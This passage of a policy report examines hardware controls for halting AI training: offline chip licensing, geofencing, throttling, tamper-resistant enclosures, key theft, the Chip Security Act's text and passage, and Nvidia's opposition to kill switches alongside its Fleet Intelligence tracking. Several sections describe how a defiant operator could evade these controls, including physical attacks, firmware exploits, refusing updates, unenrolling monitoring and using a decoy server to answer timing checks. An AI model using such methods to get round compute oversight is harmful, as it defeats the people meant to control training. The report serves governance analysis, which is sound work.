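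A regulator could also use a geofence to halt training at a licensed site, by withholding leases even from chips in their permitted location. To guard against such abuse, Petrie and colleagues suggest hiding each chip's identity from the landmarks, or letting chips rely on landmarks run by several states. Both would protect buyers from arbitrary shutdowns but also make it harder for the US government to halt training this way.

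The host state could order the phone company in the 5G design to stop cooperating, but this would only stop the chips sooner, because the regulator abroad would still hold the key that signs the leases.

### Limits on speed and links

A lock could slow a chip down instead of stopping it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated this on an Nvidia A100 by restricting its fast on-chip memory. Cutting the main shared cache to one-eighth its size reduced performance by up to 80% while a language model was processing a prompt, but had almost no effect while it was writing an answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the model while it was writing. The added circuits would be tiny, and a new limit would take full effect within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second.

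An 80% cut in speed makes a job take five times as long, so a three-month training run would take 15 months. But Ma and Forzani tested only running finished models, and training might respond differently. Their scheme could also use a signed trigger from an outside authority, which an owner could try to block like any other stop command. The restriction would be more useful for halting training if the chip slowed down automatically when its licence expired.

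Frontier training needs large numbers of chips that exchange data quickly, so limiting the links between chips could restrict it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the traffic between chips, which could make it possible to limit how many connect. A chip could enforce a limit set at the factory without a signing key or an outside connection. But a site licensed for frontier training would need a high limit, which would have to be lowered later to halt a run. O'Gara and colleagues list changing these limits securely from a distance as an unsolved problem, along with replacing a broken chip in a fixed group. Developers are also interested in training one model across several smaller clusters, which would make any cap on the size of each cluster less effective.

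### What existing products can do

AI chips already on sale have many of the parts a lock would need. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 checks the signature on its firmware before starting and rejects outdated versions. Petrie infers from this that the H100 has secure memory that could record used licences, though it may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. The H100 also supports attestation. GPUs normally have circuits for changing their own clock speed, which a lock could use to slow them down.

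Intel sells licences, called Intel On Demand, that unlock extra features on some of its processors. Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products in 2021. Petrie thinks offline licensing would probably be easier to write than those restrictions, because the firmware would not have to detect what kind of job the chip was doing. He estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six.

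None of these products gives a government a way to stop an AI chip in someone else's data centre. Nvidia told Reuters that its GPUs have no feature that lets the company or any remote party disable them, as Mujtaba reported for the technology site Wccftech. The company opposes adding one, partly because it believes kill switches create single points of failure, as it argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

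The existing features mainly lack protection against attack. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make them secure enough, because commercial versions are not usually built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

### Defending a lock against the chip's owner

Most chip security is meant to protect the owner from outsiders, but a lock for halting training has to withstand the owner, who can take the chip apart and may have a government's help.

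CNAS distinguishes between attackers who will spend little and fear discovery, those who will spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and those who will spend heavily and do not care who knows. Smugglers generally need to stay hidden. An operator that openly defied a US order with its host state's support would be in the third category, which is the hardest to stop.

Seals that reveal tampering can deter an owner who wants to keep it secret, if inspectors can visit. They would do little to stop an owner who tampers openly, so the lock would also have to disable the chip when someone attacked it. In the FlexHEG design, the enclosure would respond to an attack by erasing the chip's secret keys, and it could also permanently destroy the chip's ability to compute. This mechanism would work separately from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

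An online post, *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, argues that detecting an attack is harder than building the self-destruct mechanism. A sensor that missed an attack would leave the lock vulnerable, while an overly sensitive one could destroy an expensive chip during ordinary maintenance.

Some small security devices already use protective enclosures. Petrie and Aarne count four with the highest rating under the main US government standard and know of no public report that anyone has broken them, although researchers have broken an older IBM device. It is unclear whether the four could withstand an attack by a state. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out far more heat than these devices do. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both tamper-resistant hardware and the enforcement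 of limits on computing as unsolved problems.

The lock can be breakable as long as each chip takes a lot of work to unlock. In the earlier example, the operator would need to unlock 80,000 chips to continue at full speed. If each took one laboratory a day, 100 laboratories would need more than two years. A flaw in the firmware would be much more serious, because the operator could exploit it on every chip at once. Updates can fix such a flaw, but the operator could refuse to install them unless the chip required updates to keep running.

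Petrie says that physical attacks could defeat his firmware design, though such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. He intends the embedded design mainly to stop a secret, privately funded project with about $1 billion to spend. Resisting a state that openly tried to unlock the chips is a more ambitious goal.

### Stolen and lost keys

Anyone who stole the key that signs licences could issue unlimited permissions to every chip that accepts it. In the embedded design, the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody could replace it on existing chips after a theft. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. Theft of the manufacturer's firmware key could be worse, because the thief could remove the lock from the firmware and make the altered version look genuine.

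Forzani's module checks a stop command with the same secret key that the monitor uses to create it. Anyone who extracted the key from one chip could therefore shut down that chip and any others with the same key, including other people's.

If an attacker destroyed every copy of the licensing key, no chip could renew its licence and all of them would eventually stop working for good. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions, storing keys in specialised hardware, and requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the key.

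Foreign buyers would also have to trust whoever designed the lock. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that one group of countries could deliberately leave flaws in the licensing system and use them to restrict another group's chips. They suggest that rival states design the system together, or that each side supply its own guarantee processor, with the chip locking if the two processors disagree.

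The number of signatures a licence needs determines who can order a halt. If three governments must all sign, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing, but if one signature is enough, all three must refuse. The US government could impose a halt alone only if it had sole control of the key or if every licence needed its signature. If the host state could also issue valid licences by itself, it could keep the training run going.

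## What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would order the Commerce Department to require some reliable check that exported AI chips have not ended up in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It would not give the US government a way to shut down a chip. Its sponsors have loosened the act considerably since introducing it, and have dropped an early plan to study ways of disabling smuggled chips. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing it as part of the annual defence bill.

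### The smuggling behind the bill

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

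Smuggling is hidden, so its scale is uncertain, but single cases can be large. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people, apparently the Super Micro defendants, with illegally moving $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Chinese-language article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik that relays an NBC report. An H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, so $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000, enough for a frontier training run by Barnett's estimate. The servers presumably held fewer, because part of their price covers other components.

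Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained about smuggling and also cited reports that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Chip Security Act would do little about remote use, because a chip in Malaysia passes a location check whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. The November BIS rule on renting chips does address remote use. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Congress is considering alongside the Chip Security Act, now covers it too (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

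### The May 2025 bill

The *Chip Security Act*, which Representative Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before it was exported, reexported or transferred. The bill allowed any verification method that was feasible on the date of enactment. Licence holders would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its approved location, had reached a different user, or had been tampered with.

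The Act would also have required Commerce to study, within a year, what other mechanisms to build into exported chips. The subjects included "workload verification methods", which confirm what a chip is computing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The mechanisms could have served "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Secretary of Commerce considered appropriate. Commerce would have had to require any mechanism it judged appropriate within two years of finishing the study.

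The earlier version of the bill came much closer to mandating remote disablement than later versions do. Its item on functionality concerned only smuggled chips, but nobody can tell at the factory which chips will be smuggled, so a lock would have to go into all of them. Whoever could trigger the lock might then be able to use it on chips at licensed sites too. With workload checks as well, Commerce could have learned which sites were running large training jobs. But the bill ordered only a study of these ideas, and Commerce might have rejected both.

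### What the June 2026 version would require

Within about two months, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up text dated 15 July, first loosened the requirements. It extended the deadline to a year and listed on-site audits and company certificates among the acceptable checks. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House defence bill at the end of June, kept those changes and gave Commerce more discretion.

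| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What the check must show | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern" |
| Accepted methods | Any feasible form of location verification | Audits, company statements, timing checks, or others that Commerce finds convincing |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Licence holders must make them | Commerce may require them |
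| Later additions to the requirement | Commerce must require those it judges appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Study of ways to change how smuggled chips work | Yes | No |
| Waiver | None | Possible after several findings and 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Kill switches | No mention | Nothing in the section directs Commerce to require them |

The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but they are unrelated to the signed replies that chips give. A company would confirm periodically that it could account for all its chips. The signatory could be a company headquartered in the United States, a subsidiary of such a company, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce would also have to be satisfied that the American company kept continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This option suits American cloud companies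 that run their own data centres abroad. The condition about control mentions only American companies, so it is unclear what a foreign signatory would have to prove.

On-site audits are easier to deceive than timing checks, as the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest. Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that it stopped supplying in June 2025, raised suspicion but did not settle whether the company had diverted chips to China. Mollman reports that Huang told senators Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look at some of the boxes in its data centres, though he still did not believe that it had diverted chips. Timed replies from the chips could have shown whether they were still in the region.

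Commerce would choose among the methods and could vary its choice by region and company according to the risk of diversion. For example, it could require timing checks in Malaysia and accept periodic inventories in Japan. Its proposed rules would also have to explain how the requirement works in countries where privacy laws, or laws requiring data to be stored domestically, interfere with it.

Commerce would also help decide how much the law required of it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires it only to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce sends to Congress. Those recommendations must be effective at detecting smuggling, but also cost-effective and compatible with American technological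 leadership. If Commerce disliked timing checks, it could recommend audits and then require nothing more.

Under the 2025 bill, a licence holder would have had to report a chip in any unapproved location. Under the June text, a check need only show that a chip is not in a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce adds. A chip moved from Malaysia to Thailand without permission could therefore pass, although the move might still break the ordinary licensing rules. Chips in a licensed data centre would also pass, whatever model they were training.

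The schedule is slow compared with a training run. If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to:

- report its recommendations to Congress by late July 2027;
- propose rules by late September 2027;
- issue a final rule by the end of December 2027;
- finish a first assessment of possible improvements by the end of 2028, then repeat it annually for three years.

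Commerce would have up to two years after the first assessment, until the end of 2030, to require any improvement that it identified.

Commerce could waive the requirements only if it found, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, that the checks placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its existing export powers had not solved the problem of foreign chips that escape the rules. Commerce would then send Congress a detailed quantitative justification. The July 2025 draft required only seven days' notice, but Commerce first had to try extending US controls to foreign-made chips.

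The June text would also let Commerce keep a register of each chip's location and current user. The department could compel companies that design, make, sell, guard or distribute the chips to supply the information. BIS has no such register today. During a halt, a register would help officials establish which chips were at a site and who was using them.

The Act's main requirement applies to a chip that "is exported", so it would probably begin with new shipments and transfers. It would cover data-centre products, but not ordinary processors, most network switch chips or chips inside the United States. Commerce could also verify the location of a chip that "has been exported", which includes chips already abroad.

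### Does the bill forbid kill switches?

The bill's text does not ban kill switches, although supporters have answered fears of remote shutdown by saying that it "explicitly forbids" them. It contains a rule of construction, which governs how officials and courts interpret the rest of the section. Under that rule, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" take any of several listed actions. The first is to require any mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

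Because this clause uses the word "direct", the Chip Security Act cannot be read as obliging Commerce to require kill switches, but Commerce may still be free to require them. A ban would state that the Secretary may not require a kill switch. The July 2025 draft already used the word "directing", and the sponsors kept this wording through nearly a year of revisions.

Under another item in the same list, the section does not direct the Secretary of Commerce to limit "any other enforcement authority" under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export control law, or under any other law. Commerce would therefore keep whatever power it now has to make a kill switch a condition of an export licence. BIS already attaches conditions to some of its approvals, such as keeping inventory logs. Nobody has tested whether a condition could require a lock inside the chip, and the bill would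 not settle the question.

The bill might even slightly expand Commerce's powers. After its later assessments, Commerce "may" require improved security mechanisms. Those assessments must still examine any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips, which could include a lock. Because the provision is optional, Commerce could use it to require a lock without claiming that Congress had directed it to.

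The supporters have a stronger case about what the sponsors intended. The clause lists kill switches and geofencing as things the bill does not call for. The sponsors also removed workload verification, the study of changes to smuggled chips, and the broad reference to foreign policy objectives. Every example in the definition of a chip security mechanism is a way to show that nobody has diverted a chip. A company fighting a kill-switch rule could cite all of this to argue persuasively that the act gave Commerce no authority for the rule. Its case would be weaker if Commerce relied on its other powers.

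Similarly, the section does not direct Commerce to require location verification that needs physical changes to a chip, but it does not prohibit such a requirement either. This would make little difference in the first year, because the main requirement is limited to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Commerce could reconsider when it assessed improvements, and locks that need new circuits might become relevant then.

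### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. The trials of timing checks suggest that the basic technique works, but they were far too small to show how it would perform across a worldwide fleet. If it performs poorly, Commerce could use audits instead, which the version of the bill that passed the committee in March allows.

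The association also fears that the bill would reduce American companies' exports, Sputnik reports. The bill's sponsors expect it to increase them. According to a passage in the May 2025 version, better detection of smuggling would allow looser export controls and larger shipments to more countries. In a letter to congressional leaders, three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, similarly predicted faster export approvals and bigger supply contracts. They acknowledged that they would benefit because they develop tracking technology.

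The bill does not guarantee exporters looser controls. Commerce would have to include in its reports any recommendations it had for more flexible rules on chips with security mechanisms, but BIS would not have to adopt them. An exporter could therefore pay for the checks and still wait just as long for its licences.

Mandatory checks could also create security weaknesses, because they involve extra software and a connection to an outside server. The June text would have Commerce examine this risk when it considers improvements, and give priority to reducing it. However, the rule of construction covers only mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The July 2025 draft omitted the word "meaningfully", so the later version leaves more room for small weaknesses.

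Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, so a company might know when to expect one and move incriminating equipment beforehand. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at random or at very short notice. The bill's wording would allow Commerce to write surprise visits into its rules, but would not require it to.

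Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long and that some fall after AI might become dangerously capable. But Rehman notes that they are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner. A year is also about how long Avellar and Grunewald thought regulators and companies would need to put timing checks in place. The possible four-year wait for improvements is harder to defend, because smugglers would have that long to study the first checks.

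In July 2026, after reports that the Senate would add three chip measures to its defence bill, the Chinese government denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

### The route through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A measure in that bill is much more likely to become law than one that needs its own votes in both chambers.

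*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news article republished by the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, reported on 15 July that a package of changes to the Senate defence bill would include the Chip Security Act. The package would also include the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, led the effort to include all three. The Trump administration had not yet taken a public position on any of them.

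In August, the right-leaning groups Foundation for American Innovation, American Compass and Heritage Action urged House Republican leaders to pass the measures (Chalfant 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). By 15 October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators then had to agree on a single text. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged lawmakers to pass a bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

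Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that Scott first signalled his support on 3 December, the day of Huang's testimony. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal.

Chip measures have been dropped from the defence bill before. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act.

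As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had not released the final text, though Bloomberg reported that they might do so within days. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that negotiators have kept an alternative to timing checks. Both chambers must still pass the combined bill, and the president must sign it. The June 2026 clauses on waivers and kill switches remain provisional until the text is public.

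## Why does Nvidia reject kill switches but track chips?

Nvidia opposes kill switches because they would let someone other than the owner stop a chip. Its Fleet Intelligence software reports on chips but cannot stop them, so the company can promote it and still oppose remote disablement. In 2025, Nvidia also defended monitoring software on the grounds that customers could choose whether to use it, but it is now taking that choice away from some of them.

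### Nvidia's security argument

In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described a bill that Representative Foster was planning. It would have required regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, said that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

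Nvidia published its case against such controls that August, shortly after Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected backdoors. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

Nvidia's main argument is that a built-in control creates a single point of failure, because an attacker who takes over a mechanism that can stop every chip can stop them all. Security engineers usually prefer "defense in depth", which means layering protections so that no one flaw can bring down a system. Nvidia also points to Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors that researchers disclosed in 2018. Companies and governments rushed to fix them, and Nvidia thinks it would be perverse to add a comparable weakness on purpose.

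The main problem with this argument is that Nvidia's customers already depend on a single point of failure, the key Nvidia uses to sign its chips' firmware. A thief who stole this key, or Nvidia itself under a government order, could write firmware that stops the chips, and the chips would accept it as genuine.

Nvidia also decides which chips count as trustworthy. When it builds firmware, it records the values that an untampered chip should report. In a May 2026 technical post, Nvidia says its attestation service compares each chip's signed report with those values and returns a pass or fail.

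Still, the owner has some protection against a bad update, because somebody with access to the server has to install it. An owner who distrusts a new version can keep running the old one, and a chip that fails Nvidia's integrity check keeps working. A kill switch would remove that protection. Firmware signing is already a single point of failure in Nvidia's chips, but a lock could make it more dangerous. The danger would be greatest with stop commands, because someone who stole a licensing key could only use it to let chips run.

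Nvidia supports its warning by listing systems that rely on its GPUs, including MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and games consoles. Most proposals would exempt these and put locks only in data-centre chips. Some risk would remain, because a data centre may rent some of its chips to a hospital and others to an AI developer. A simple on-off lock would stop the hospital's work as well.

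Nvidia also writes that a "good" secret backdoor cannot exist. But researchers have published the main designs for locks, buyers would know that their chips contained one, and outside experts could test it, as Nvidia recommends for other security features. It is harder to say whether a buyer has really consented to a lock if they accept it because no comparable chip comes without one.

### The Clipper chip

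Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt telephone calls. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could listen in.

According to Nvidia, researchers found flaws in the Clipper system that could let attackers tamper with it, and users distrusted it because it had a government backdoor. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government abandoned the scheme within a few years.

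The Clipper chip's best-known flaw let users keep its strong encryption while preventing the government from decrypting their calls through escrow. Each chip sent a block of data with the call, which investigators needed to find the right key. The receiving chip checked this block with a code that had only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could generate false blocks until one passed.

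The same thing could happen to a kill switch, which also has to work against the chip's owner. So the Clipper case is at least as much a reason to worry that a kill switch might fail to stop a defiant operator as that criminals might take control of it.

Key escrow required the government to store secrets that could expose private conversations, whereas under offline licensing the regulator would hold a key for signing permissions. Someone who stole or misused that key could do serious economic damage, but could not use it to read a customer's data or copy an AI model.

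The comparison with Clipper is strongest on trust. Clipper's designers expected people to buy a security product whose maker had deliberately left a way in for one government. A foreign data centre that bought a chip only Washington could unlock would be in a similar position.

### Optional software and permanent hardware

Nvidia rejected the comparison between a kill switch and the phone features that locate or erase a stolen device. It said those features are optional software that the user controls, whereas a kill switch in the hardware would be a permanent flaw that the user could not remove. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

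The distinction is useful, but it combines the separate issues of whether the feature is hardware or software, whether the owner can refuse it, and whether it can stop the machine. For example, Petrie's offline licensing design could be delivered as firmware, with no new circuits, and still be compulsory. A location check could rely on a key built permanently into the chip and be unable to stop the machine.

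Supporters of the Chip Security Act used this gap to defend the bill. The CAIS Action Fund quoted Nvidia's slogan against backdoors, kill switches and spyware and answered, "Neither do we." The reply works for location checks, because a chip can show where it is without anyone being able to turn it off. It is less convincing as a guarantee about the future, because the bill does not forbid kill switches.

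### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025, four months after the post on kill switches. *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* described it as an optional service to help operators keep their GPUs running well. Nvidia made the software generally available for free in May 2026, under the name Fleet Intelligence.

An operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia (2026) lists the main ones:

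- each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory and errors, and how busy it is;
- the server's processor, disk and network use;
- the drivers and other system software it runs.

The service also checks daily that each supported chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machines, and it has published the code so that customers can confirm this.

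These readings show how hard a chip is working, but not what it is working on or who is renting it. They could still help officials check whether an operator had obeyed an order to halt training. If thousands of linked GPUs stayed close to full power for weeks after the order, a large training run would be one obvious explanation.

### How it estimates location

Fleet Intelligence groups machines into "compute zones", which normally correspond to data centres. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* manual page, the zone's name comes from the software agent on the customer's own server, and users can no longer assign it on Nvidia's website. A customer could enter the wrong name by mistake or on purpose, so the name is not evidence of where a chip is.

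The stronger evidence comes from timing. The Decoder relays a Reuters report that the software measures the communication delay between the customer's machines and Nvidia's servers, which act as landmarks. This is about as accurate as other ways of locating a computer over the internet, and generally good enough to identify the country. Nvidia did not explain the method in its May 2026 technical post, so outsiders cannot easily judge how often it might be wrong.

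At first Nvidia said little about using the software against smuggling. Its spokesperson described the software only as a way to monitor "health, integrity, and inventory", in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* (2025). Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, says Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

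In the May release, attestation worked only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service monitored the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but did not verify those chips' identities. Without a signed reply, a timing check can show that some machine is near the landmark, but not that it is the chip the customer bought. A dishonest operator might leave one server at the approved site to reply on behalf of chips that had already been moved. Hopper chips can sign such replies, so Nvidia could probably fix this with better software.

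### What it can disable, and how to leave it

Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip. Nvidia says the agent only reads data and cannot change a GPU's settings. Nvidia's *Usage* manual page lists no commands for stopping or slowing a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* (2025) points out that Nvidia could not switch off smuggled chips it saw appear in China, though the data might help it work out how they got there.

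The operator, by contrast, can switch off Fleet Intelligence. The "unenroll" command deletes the server's credentials, and the agent then sends nothing to Nvidia until somebody enrols it again. Nvidia suggests using the command when retiring a machine or moving it to another monitoring service, but an operator could also use it to try to hide a training run.

A voluntary tool is also weak against smuggling, because people who divert chips are unlikely to install it. Requiring the tool helps mainly by making missing chips easier to notice. If a neocloud has bought 1,000 GPUs and only 900 appear in Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia can ask about the other 100, as long as its sales records show who received them. Those records may be less complete when chips pass through server makers and resellers.

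On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said the software covered "over 100,000" data-centre GPUs and that the number was growing. That is about as many as one very large training run might need, and Nvidia's cloud business runs several hundred thousand. The company did not say how many of the covered chips were outside the United States.

### From opt-in to required

In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had begun requiring cloud companies in the region to register with its Fleet Intelligence software if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. The report described a condition for partner status, not a general ban on sales.

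Nvidia went further in its announcement of 30 November, saying it "will require" Fleet Intelligence for neocloud providers outside the United States, so that the providers can verify the identity and location of their products when BIS audits them. It also promised to continue inspecting customers' sites and to apply BIS's new remote-access rules worldwide. A chief compliance officer, a new post, will report to the chief executive and the board.

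Nvidia gave no start date for the tracking requirement and no penalty for refusing it. The obvious sanction would be to stop selling chips to the customer. That could matter a great deal to a neocloud planning to expand, but it would not affect the GPUs already in its racks.

Some suppliers seem willing to accept the condition. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, as saying that his company would use Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, so such a promise could be valuable. But Nvidia has not said that BIS will treat enrolment as a reason to grant a licence.

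Political pressure probably influenced the timing. In mid-November, Nvidia's board reportedly forced Huang to resign after news of his relationship with a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that Nvidia had investigated. The board reinstated him 11 days later. Nvidia announced the tracking about a week after that, on the eve of his closed-door questioning in the House. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) presents the announcement as a response to pressure in Washington. The scandal cannot fully explain the announcement, because Bloomberg had reported the Southeast Asian condition before Huang resigned.

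### What Foster and Huang said

In an MIT Technology Review interview published on 12 November 2026, Foster said Nvidia had privately agreed that location checks were possible. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster said Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", but when technical safeguards came up, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

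Foster is a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, so he has an interest in showing that the industry's objections are weak. No document supports his recollection. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia decided to require location checks from a whole class of customers, which makes his account more plausible. That decision is also hard to reconcile with the Semiconductor Industry Association's statement in March that tracking was "potentially infeasible". A legal duty covering every exporter is a bigger task than one company's software for its own chips, but Nvidia designs most of the chips in question.

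Foster's account concerns tracking and gives no sign that Nvidia accepts remote disablement. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, verified before the chip could connect. That resembles the plan he described to Reuters in 2025. Nvidia therefore has some reason to worry that tracking could lead to locks, since at least one supporter of the tracking bill wants both.

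Huang admitted to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers are getting Nvidia's chips into China, which removed another objection to tracking. The CAIS Action Fund quotes him as claiming earlier that there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. At the hearing, according to Mollman, he maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards. CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) reports that he also planned to promise senators that he would "get to the bottom of" the matter.

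If smuggling is real, Nvidia can no longer argue that location checks address an imaginary problem. The senators wanted more than assurances, and Scott, the committee's chairman, asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. A tool that Nvidia runs may not satisfy him, because the company would be supervising its own customers.

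### Does the requirement fit the 2025 position?

The requirement is consistent with Nvidia's opposition to remote disablement, but it does not fit the company's defence of monitoring as voluntary.

| | Fleet Intelligence as first offered | Fleet Intelligence as a requirement | A kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider stop the chip? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the owner know about it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the maker discloses it |
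| Can the owner remove it? | Yes | Yes, but this would break Nvidia's condition | Not without defeating the lock |
| Where is it? | Software on the server | Software on the server | The chip's circuits or firmware |

The tracking software is still visible and removable, and it cannot stop a GPU. In August 2025 Nvidia said it supported tools that work "with the user's knowledge and consent". But Nvidia now expects some buyers to install the software, so a foreign neocloud will know about it but will have to consent to keep its supplier satisfied.

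Nvidia could defend this by arguing that companies routinely attach conditions to sales and that neoclouds can buy from other suppliers. That defence is weaker because Nvidia's chips dominate the market. Advocates of kill switches could also argue that nobody has to buy a chip with a lock. Nvidia's best remaining argument against a lock is that it could do more harm, since a mistaken shutdown stops a customer's work while a mistaken location report leads to an investigation.

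The requirement also sets a precedent for imposing other software on foreign operators. Fleet Intelligence cannot install firmware, so it could not deliver a lock by itself. But Nvidia could require future buyers to install firmware that contains a lock, and a law like the one Foster plans might force it to. An operator that already had enough chips for its training run could refuse the new firmware and keep training.

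## What did China's regulators allege about Nvidia's chips?

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip the company sold in China. A backdoor is a hidden or unavoidable way into a system for someone other than its owner. The CAC suggested that the technology for remotely tracking and shutting down Nvidia's chips was ready, but it cited only American lawmakers and unnamed experts. China's government has since restricted purchases of several Nvidia chips, probably for reasons well beyond the alleged backdoors.

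### The summons

Nvidia designed the H20 in late 2023 to stay within US export limits. 德正 (2025), writing for Deutsche Welle's Chinese service, reports that the chip has 15% to 30% of the H100's performance and makes up 80% of Nvidia's revenue in China. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, shortly before the summons.

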